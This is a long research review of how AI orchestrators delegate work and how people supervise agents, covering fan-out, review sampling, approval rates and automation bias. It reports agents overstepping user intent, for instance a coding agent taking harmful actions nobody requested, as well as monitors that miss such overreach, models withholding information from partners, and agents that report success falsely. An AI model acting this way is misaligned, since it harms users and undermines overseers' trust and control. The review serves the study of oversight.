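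When they could keep working while their workers ran, some of the orchestrators often made the elementary mistake of acting on partial results or declaring the job finished before every worker had reported. With few instructions, orchestrators scored about six points lower when they could keep working than when they had to wait. Telling them to collect every report before proceeding removed the difference.

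### What goes missing in a handover

When an orchestrator assigns a task, it has to put what it knows into a brief, and the worker has to put what it finds into a reply. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to simple facts in this exchange. The questions covered the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, the growth rates of national economies and the launch years of products, usually four or five at a time. In one set-up, an agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator without web access had to give each question to a worker that could search, and saw only the worker's final answer. The orchestrator and its workers ran on the same model, either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or one of two open models.

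The single agent and the orchestrator both answered 77% of questions correctly when the facts dated from before the models' training data ended. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator 66%. When the orchestrator could choose between delegating and answering from memory, it scored 64%. GPT-5 had the largest drop. On questions about economic growth in 2025, it got 89% right on its own and 35% when it had to delegate.

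Some of the errors were in the briefs GPT-5 gave its workers. *The Night We Met* is the title of both a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, published after GPT-5's training, and an older song. The user was asking about the novel, but GPT-5 told its worker to find the song's release year, and the worker correctly replied 2015. For another new novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked its worker about a film of that name. The worker saw the right book three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed that on to the user.

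GPT-5 habitually added such details to its briefs. For older books, the details were usually right and could help the worker search. But when GPT-5 said what kind of work a new book's title referred to, it was right only 4–6% of the time. Agents that searched for themselves also made wrong assumptions, but they had a better chance of noticing the conflict because they could see both the assumption and the search results.

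Information about problems was also lost when workers reported back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, an agent working alone saw the refusal and could look elsewhere. It still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% with an orchestrator. In one case, the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The worker didn't report the block, so the orchestrator kept sending the same request.

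For newer facts, orchestrators sent out the same task again even after 8.8% of correct replies. With one open model, a worker correctly reported that a novel had come out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022 and rejected the answer as wrong. Telling workers to report failed searches, or forbidding repeated queries, helped only to a limited extent.

Delegation may have looked worse here than it would on larger jobs. Its main advantage is that no single agent has to keep track of everything, and one agent can easily keep track of five books. The results also differed between models. The weaker open model, Qwen, did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons, by up to 25 percentage points.

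The same thing could happen with the pension fund's benchmark. Suppose the trustees have switched to an index that launched this year and has a similar name to an older one. The orchestrator mistakes it for the older index and adds that index's provider to the brief. The worker then calculates the comparison correctly but uses the wrong index. The orchestrator could avoid this by copying the entry from the client's file into the brief word for word, or by letting the worker read the file.

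Some agents fail to pass on information they already have. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave eight models identical instructions to maximise their group's revenue, in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication, which let them distinguish models that couldn't use information from models that didn't share it. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by doing so. A fixed procedure for exchanging information roughly doubled the results of the models that lacked skill, and small rewards for sharing helped the models that withheld information.

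These are older models, and the newer GPT-5.6 teams show that coordination can improve results. But a model that does a task well isn't necessarily good at working with others. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on software did worse than one alone. A firm choosing an orchestrator would learn more from testing it with the agents it will manage than from its score working alone.

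### Picking the right worker

An orchestrator that can use several models also has to decide which one gets a task. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DecisionBench* with 11 models from seven companies, where each model could hand parts of its work to any of the others. The researchers first measured each model's ability in seven skills, such as finding information and doing calculations. They then ran more than 23,000 tasks and checked how often a delegated task went to the model with the best record in the skill the task seemed to need.

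Orchestrators given only a list of names picked the best model 14.2% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected from choosing at random among ten others. When they could look up each model's record as needed, they picked the best one 29.5% of the time. They did so only 20.8% of the time when their instructions included a description based on the same record from the start. With a description based on companies' own claims and public rankings, they picked the best model 7.5% of the time, less often than with names alone.

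However, choosing better workers didn't lead to better results. The study detected no difference in average quality across the five set-ups. One reason is that the models rarely delegated, so their choice of worker made little difference. They delegated 89 times in more than 7,000 runs on customer service tasks, and less than once for every two tasks on general research questions.

Some models also favoured workers from their own company. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though this figure rests on only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to avoid other Google models. If an investment firm pays for several models to get independent views, its orchestrator might still send most of the work to models from the company that made it.

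Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation could raise success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. This upper limit assumes that each whole task goes to the best model for its main skill and that the model does as well as it did in the earlier measurements. Much of the gain would come from weak orchestrators handing everything to stronger models. That could be sensible, but a firm could get much of the same benefit by using the stronger model in the first place.

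### Leaving the schedule to a program

Ordinary software wouldn't make several of these mistakes, such as losing track of a worker that is still running or adding the wrong author to a brief. That suggests a third option besides a human or an AI orchestrator. A person draws up the task graph once, or approves one that a model proposes, and a program then runs it, calling on agents only to carry out the individual tasks.

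For the quarterly report, the program would start each task as soon as the ones it depends on had finished. It would run the checks after each task. If a check failed, it would allow perhaps two more attempts, and if those also failed, it would stop and notify the account manager. The email would wait for the account manager's approval because the program has no other way to send it.

When a program sets the schedule, an engineer can read it before it runs and test it without paying for a model. The same inputs always lead to the same order of work, and if a step goes wrong, the log shows which one. The program also needs no tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) to choose the next step. The agents that carry out the steps are no more reliable, but their mistakes don't change the schedule.

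Masters and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support. The manager that did best on goal completion assigned every task at the start, and the simulator then ran each one as soon as it was ready. In effect, a model chose the workers and a program did the rest. But that manager also broke more constraints than the one that kept reasoning, and Kim and colleagues' independent teams show the risk of having a program collect results without comparing them. The schedule therefore has to include checks from the start.

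Programs struggle when the plan itself is wrong. If the cover letter fails its check because the worker copied last quarter's benchmark, sending the same brief again may produce the same letter. A program can add the failure message to the next brief if someone has designed it to, but it can't determine that the trustees changed benchmarks halfway through the quarter and that the report should explain this. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) similarly argues that fixed communication protocols are too rigid for the variety of real-world situations.

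A firm can combine an ordinary program with an AI orchestrator. The program handles the order of work, retries and permissions, and calls the orchestrator only when a step fails in a way the schedule doesn't cover. The orchestrator then proposes a change to the plan, which the program can hold until a person approves it. This works well for reports that follow the same pattern every quarter. In research where each result determines the next question, almost every step would be an exception, so the orchestrator would direct most of the work.

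### Figures from practice

One of the largest jobs of this kind outside the laboratory is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system. A single engineer used about 50 workflows of agents to port 535,496 lines in 11 days, an average of nearly 48,700 lines a day. Reading a day's output at one line per second would take 13 and a half hours, so the engineer can't have checked it all by eye and must have relied heavily on automatic tests and other agents.

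The figures measure volume and time, not how often the engineer had to step in to fix a workflow or how many faults remained. A port is also a favourable case for AI orchestration because the old program shows what the new one should do, as in Samway and colleagues' experiment, and nobody has to decide what is worth building. The port shows that one person can direct a very large amount of well-specified work, but an account manager who wants a frank letter to the trustees has no old version to compare it with.

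AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own research, where the goals are less clear. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. A model may misjudge its own contribution, and the company has an interest in the result. The rise since February is probably more informative than the 26%, if the ratings stayed consistent as the models changed.

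OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This, too, was the company's own measurement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

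That share covers only successful tasks, so the agents finished an even smaller proportion of all tasks without help. For example, if 80 of 100 tasks had succeeded and people had stepped in on 45 of those, the agents would have completed 35 on their own. The figure also combines different kinds of help. Supplying a password takes seconds and requires no understanding of the project, but someone must have followed the work to notice that an agent has spent three hours on the wrong question.

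## How many agents can one person supervise?

A supervisor may notice within minutes that an agent is working on the wrong question when following only that agent, but may take hours when following twenty. Robotics researchers faced this problem about two decades ago, when they asked how many machines one operator could manage. They use the term fan-out for the number of robots or agents one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting.

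*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates fan-out from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

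Suppose each agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While one agent works, the person has time for 30 / 5 = 6 others, so they can supervise 7 in all, a fan-out of 7. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the person has time for only 3 others, and fan-out falls to 4.

Making agents more independent doesn't necessarily raise the number one person can supervise. An agent that works alone for three hours may produce so much that the person needs an hour to read it, and the limit is again 180 / 60 + 1 = 4 agents. Writing instructions can also take up the time saved. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take so much effort that the operator would be worse off.

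The formula gives an upper limit for agents that are identical and don't depend on one another. In a mixed group, each agent has to be able to work alone for as long as the person needs to deal with all the others. If four agents each need 5 minutes of the person's time, each has to be able to work alone for 15 minutes. If one of them can manage only 10, the group is too large, even if the other three could work all day. In the quarterly report, the agents also depend on each other, so a worker waiting for help with the fund's return also delays the cover letter.

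### Why the real number is usually lower

The formula is exact only if agents need help in turn and at regular intervals. In practice, two of them will sometimes need it at once. If the times for the seven agents in the first example vary randomly around 30 and 5 minutes, then in the simplest queueing model each agent waits about eight minutes for attention on average, although the person is idle for almost a fifth of the time.

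Whether this waiting matters depends on the work. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the maximum team size was always at least as high as fan-out. That maximum is based on how much the whole team gets done, and an eighth agent can use some of the person's idle time even if every agent then waits longer. The order in which the person dealt with waiting robots also made a large difference in the paper's simulations. A ten-minute wait may be acceptable for a question about chart colours, but not when someone needs to stop an agent that is deleting files.

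Switching between agents also takes time. Crandall and colleagues point out that people need a moment to catch up when they return to a robot, and that its performance may keep falling in the meantime. If catching up adds 2 minutes to each 5-minute intervention, fan-out drops from 7 to 30 / 7 + 1 ≈ 5.3, so one person could supervise five agents.

Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of an intervention into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. Choosing and understanding both get harder as the number of robots grows. They think the need to regain context probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Software can choose for the person, but the person may then need longer to work out why it picked that robot. The software can also choose badly. In their example, a security system shows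 the guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so whenever it is windy the guard sees trees waving in the car park.

People also misjudge how long a machine can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In an experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model predicts that the shortfall grows as the supervisor's estimate gets further from the robot's real ability. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes but an account manager checks it after 10, the manager can supervise only three agents instead of seven. If the manager waits an hour, the agent does poor work for the last 30 minutes.

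Estimating neglect time is probably harder for language-model agents than for robots. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can move toward its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. A language-model agent can appear to make progress on a failing approach for much longer, because it keeps producing fluent text and, as the experiments with missing constraints showed, may report success after breaking a rule it never saw.

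### Checking a sample of the actions

Instead of following each agent, a firm can have people review some of the agents' actions. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 50 agents each take 20 actions an hour, and a person reviews one action in ten for two minutes:

$$50 \times 20 \times \frac{1}{10} \times 2 = 200 \text{ minutes of review per hour}$$

That workload would take 3.3 people working without breaks, so the firm needs at least four reviewers. A single reviewer could keep up by checking only 3% of the actions, or by spending 36 seconds on each instead of two minutes. Either way, the firm would nominally have a human in the loop.

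Which actions a person reviews matters more here than how many agents there are. If the firm sends only irreversible actions to a person, and these are one in a hundred, the reviews take 20 minutes of each hour, which one person can easily manage. But then nobody looks at the other 99%, including the calculation behind a report that someone later approves for sending.

### Supervising through a summary

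Zhou, citing a survey of research on robot swarms, writes that the effort of directly coordinating agents grows at least in proportion to their number. It can grow faster if the agents' results have to fit together. Five agents form 10 pairs whose work might conflict, and ten agents form 45.

An AI orchestrator can reduce this effort by combining its workers' reports into one summary. Suppose an orchestrator runs ten workers for half an hour at a time, after which its supervisor needs 10 minutes to read the summary and respond. By the fan-out formula, the supervisor can manage four such orchestrators and, through them, 40 workers. If the supervisor had to spend 10 minutes on each worker instead, the limit would be four workers.

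In Zhou's *OrchVis* design, the person first sees only the main goals and the progress towards them. Which worker has which task stays hidden unless the person opens that information. Zhou argues that people look at outcomes first and examine the process only when a result seems wrong. But if the summary leaves out an error, the person has no reason to look further. If the screen shows that the cover letter is complete and uses the right benchmark, the account manager won't open it and find the cheerful tone.

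The checking program in *OrchVis* reduces this dependence on the orchestrator's reports. However, when the evidence is a text or an image, the program compares facts extracted by another language model, so the check on the cover letter depends on that model reading it correctly. Zhou also cites user studies in which people preferred working through an orchestrator to handling several agents themselves, but preferring less work doesn't show that they still knew what the agents were doing. The account manager could check this by occasionally comparing a few workers' files with the summary.

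### Editing the plan by hand

People can also inspect and change the plan itself. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays an orchestrator's plan as an editable task graph. The 13 volunteers all worked at one American research lab and used language models daily. Each received eight questions, such as the distance between the birthplaces of two prize-winning athletes, along with plans that could contain errors. They had to repair each plan and get the right answer.

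All 13 participants used two versions of the system, with four questions for each, and the researchers varied which version came first. In the basic version, participants could change single tasks and arrows by hand or ask the model to revise the whole plan. The full version also let them ask for changes to a selected part of the plan, and merge or split tasks with the model's help.

The researchers expected the extra tools to lead to better plans, but participants made slightly better plans with the basic version. Merging and splitting with the tools did take less mental effort than making the same changes by hand, and feedback on a selected part reduced the number of messages people had to send. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty was checking whether an edit still fitted the rest of the plan, and faster editing doesn't help with that.

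A separate test of the model supports this explanation. On school mathematics problems, plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan in response to feedback, but 55% of the time when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. Showing it the rest of the plan raised this to 66%. Focusing on one part saves effort, but correcting that part can break another part of the plan.

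Participants also examined intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired, they accepted answers that looked plausible. Their trust in the model's help with merging and splitting grew over the session. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, much less than a working day. There were few participants, all experienced users, so the small difference in plan quality may not hold elsewhere. The system also ran on old models, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Better models would make fewer errors in their plans, but people would still get tired while checking them.

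### What reviewers did when output doubled

The best evidence on how people cope with more AI output comes from a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

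Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. More people were also contributing, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

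| Share of pull requests with | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the amount of code increased, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company handled the extra code with silent approvals and AI reviewers rather than more careful review by people, and late in the period it let some pull requests through without any human review.

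It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. It is also unclear how much of the extra output came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. The main estimate is a 1.5-fold increase. The company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools, so output may grow more slowly elsewhere.

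The same pattern appears in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who were not responsible for the code they changed made about two-thirds of these requests, and they got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Some AI companies have moved further away from having people read everything agents produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." It also cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, and who described a stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people step in only for exceptions. He placed Anthropic one stage earlier. At that scale, the number of agents one person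 can supervise depends almost entirely on automatic checks, as it did for the engineer who ported Bun with about 50 workflows of agents.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people can't, development of that work stops until they can. The number of audits wouldn't have to rise in proportion to the amount of code, so the method could suit large groups of agents. But an audit only reveals that people have lost track of the work, and they would still need time to catch up or fewer agents to supervise.

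### Do good managers make good supervisors of agents?

Fan-out also depends on the person, since some people get the information they need much faster than others. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether people who lead human teams well also lead AI agents well. Each of 249 leaders led six groups of three people and six groups of three agents running on GPT-4o. About half led the people first, and the rest led the agents first.

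The groups solved puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. Each member had some clues that the others lacked, and followers could talk only to the leader, so the leader had to question them, combine what they knew and judge how likely each of five answers was. Beforehand, the leaders took tests of typing, general reasoning and solving similar puzzles alone.

Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with agents. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Skill at the puzzles explained part of this, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after controlling for the individual tests, so something about leading a group carried over from people to agents.

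Leaders one standard deviation above the average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below it. The better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their groups, but didn't write significantly more words. Age, gender, ethnicity and education made no difference. A positive tone was clearly associated with better results from people, but only weakly with those from agents.

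A firm could use a test like this to choose who supervises its agents, but Weidmann and colleagues haven't yet checked whether the scores predict success in real jobs. Their leaders also had only three agents, which answered questions and took no actions. Fisher and Touzani (2025), in *Weary managers of the world, get ready to learn a new skill*, argue that supervising agents takes more technical knowledge than leading people, including knowledge of the errors that models tend to make. Their article is an opinion piece, and Touzani runs an AI company, but Weidmann and colleagues' puzzles did not test this knowledge. The leaders had to draw information out of their followers, but an account manager also has to judge whether a worker's finished calculation is right.

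## Do human supervisors catch what agents get wrong?

An account manager who has calculated fund returns for years will probably notice a wrong one in a worker's draft, but someone who has spent those years approving drafts may not. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the cases it can't handle. Those are the hardest cases, and people come to them with little recent practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, arguing that the more an agent can do alone, the less prepared its supervisor is to step in.

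Supervisors can miss errors for different reasons. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can affect an expert on the first day. Attention fades over hours of watching a system that rarely needs help, and skill fades over months or years without practice. If an account manager approves a report with the wrong benchmark because they are tired, a break would help, but it would not help if they assumed the orchestrator had checked the benchmark or had forgotten how it works.

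### Experiments from before agents

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. To compare such different tasks, the researchers used a standard measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

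$$g = \frac{\text{average score of people with AI} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
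|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for supervision. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

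A rough calculation shows how much depends on that judgement. If people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of the two would be right about 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 88% of the reviews and 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 = 95% of the birds. People came fairly close to this limit with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to accept everything the AI suggested. Similarly, an account manager who is worse than the orchestrator at calculating returns may make its calculations worse by correcting them, but could still improve the cover letter because they know the trustees.

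Neither explaining the AI's answers nor stating its confidence made a detectable difference on average. This makes it less likely that having agents explain themselves more would fix supervision.

However, these experiments are a poor model of supervising agents. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and most of the tasks had a fixed set of options. Someone supervising an agent sees a long series of actions and has to work out which ones need a decision. The averages also weight every mistake equally, but a supervisor who makes ten cover letters slightly worse is still worth having if they stop one agent from deleting a production database. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, as an orchestrator would. Their combined result was g = 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the division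 may have helped or done harm.

### Stepping in during a run

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets a person supervise agents that browse the web, write code and handle files under the direction of an AI orchestrator. The person can edit the plan beforehand, pause the agents or take over their browser, and must approve risky actions. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

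*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 162 questions that required web research, calculation or reading files. The agents completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user. They asked for help on only 10% of the questions, though the simulated user also supplied the final answer on 18%, when the agents had none.

The simulated user was a language model that could not get bored and had a human-written plan for solving each question. A stronger model without those plans raised the completion rate to only 42.6%. The experiment shows that a little well-informed help can greatly improve agents' work, but it doesn't show that a human supervisor would notice when to give it.

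Microsoft also had 12 people run three tasks at the same time on the system. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report results from the same sessions, since the tasks and several quotations match. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and listing a website's tuna appetisers went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six of those attempts, the agents couldn't find the price for young people and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agents weren't using the aquarium's own website.

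The researchers then tested whether a better display would help people check finished work. In a first comparison, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agents' steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agents' assumptions. The two displays came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, but a reasonable process doesn't show that the agents carried out each step properly.

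A more careful test used 12 new participants and answers from GPT-5, half of which were wrong. The improved display linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with this display and 72.9% with the ordinary one. When they found an error, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the study's averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers.

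The new display also raised people's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale. This may be because it put a green tick next to every requirement the agents reported meeting, even if they hadn't met it. The study was small, and its participants could search the web, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. An account manager who gets a list of ticks from an orchestrator may likewise check faster and feel more confident without catching any more errors.

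### How developers check their agents

Outside experiments, people choose how closely to check agents' work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Supervisors did much of their oversight before the agents started. They set limits, for example by listing things an agent must never delete. They also planned the work with the agent and split it into pieces small enough to test separately. During a run they could read the agent's log and intervene, but they rarely did. They talked about reviewing the finished code more than any other kind of oversight.

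Any arrangement that puts a person on the loop depends on someone watching, so the lack of monitoring is a warning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could skip monitoring partly because they gave agents small, quick tasks. Intervening also wasn't very effective. One developer said an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

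Reviewing code was slow because the developers hadn't written it. One spent a long time trying to understand the code just to make a change about as small as a font size. If an agent fixed one problem, the developers had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. They used several shortcuts to keep up:

- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They assumed that the agent had done what its plan said.
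- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit".

Passing a test proves only that the code does what the test checks, and agents often write the tests too. In the pension fund's report, the cheerful cover letter passes every check because nobody wrote a check for tone. Another developer became more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right if their models tend to make the same mistakes.

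Developers take these shortcuts partly because reading every line gives up much of the time the agent saved. Some still read every line of code that other systems relied on, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations that give good-enough oversight. Interviews can't show whether it was good enough, because nobody counted the errors that got through. The evidence is also limited to developers who worked mostly at well-funded companies and described the agents of mid-2025.

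### What a 97% approval rate means

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval before each file write or shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

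This looks like automation bias, but a careful user would also approve most requests if most of them were harmless. The approval rate combines two kinds of decision:

$$\text{approval rate} = (1 - d)(1 - f) + d \times m$$

Here d is the share of requests that are dangerous, f is the share of harmless requests that the user rejects, and m is the share of dangerous requests that the user approves. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. A user who catches all of them and rejects 2% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they prefer another method, approves 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97% of requests. A user who reads nothing and rejects 3% of requests at random also approves 97%. The rise from 93% could likewise mean that users became less careful or that the agent became better at proposing sensible commands.

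Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan contains choices they can disagree with, such as the method, whereas a single command may mean little on its own. But users may also reject a plan because they changed their minds, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

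Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so adding a person to the automated check would have made almost no difference in this experiment. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers probably did worse than engineers would in their own systems, because a bad command in the test environment could not destroy anything they cared about. The drop over a session suggests that attention fades, but people who click through requests quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic designed the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a firm shouldn't count on a person to stop a dangerous command just because the software asks for approval.

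Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took at least one seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A language model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

The automated check also misses some cases of overreach. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had actually overstepped. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a pull request without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. A user who is paying attention would know whether they had meant to allow that. Anthropic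 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The same check covers work that one agent gives another. A worker agent treats the orchestrator's brief as if it came from the user, so a task can look authorised even if the user never wanted it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the orchestrator assigns it and reviews the worker's actions when the worker reports back.

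### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

When auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the automated check has already made the easy decisions, and the user may not have followed the work for hours. This is the situation Bainbridge described, even if the check is better than a person at most of the decisions it takes over.

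Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task lose skill as well as attention. With fewer chances to look for evidence, question assumptions and practise the work, they gradually become less able to judge it, and beginners may never learn how. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and training produces agents whose mistakes are harder to notice.

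The claim about skill is plausible, but there is little evidence that it applies to supervising agents. The paper cites research on other uses of AI, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither the interviews nor the experiments with Magentic-UI and Claude Code followed supervisors for long enough to show a loss of skill, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. The paper also relies on the developer interviews for several of its points about agents, and Samir Passi is an author of both, so the two aren't independent evidence.

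Some of the paper's remedies make people think before they approve. A reviewer might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies save reviewers' attention for the decisions that need it, by having software check whatever requires no judgement and by showing related actions together. Employers can also schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the output.

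Before opening the draft of the quarterly report, the account manager could write down what the trustees need to hear. If they have written "explain three bad quarters", a cheerful letter will look wrong at once. They could also calculate the fund's return themselves once a year, so that they can still recognise a wrong figure.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference explains why supervising agents is harder than judging search results, but people may still learn to do it. Claude Code's users already seem to examine plans more closely than single commands.

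Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools won't solve the problem, because a better display can't cure fatigue or replace missing expertise. The Magentic-UI experiment supports this, since its participants missed just as many errors with the improved display. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that oversight will become unnecessary once agents reliably do what people want. They say that nobody has shown agents will become this reliable, and that training them on human approval is a doubtful way to get there if people approve carelessly.

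The paper doesn't test these remedies on people supervising agents, and they have drawbacks. It acknowledges early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Supervisors could also start clicking through an extra question before every approval without thinking about it.

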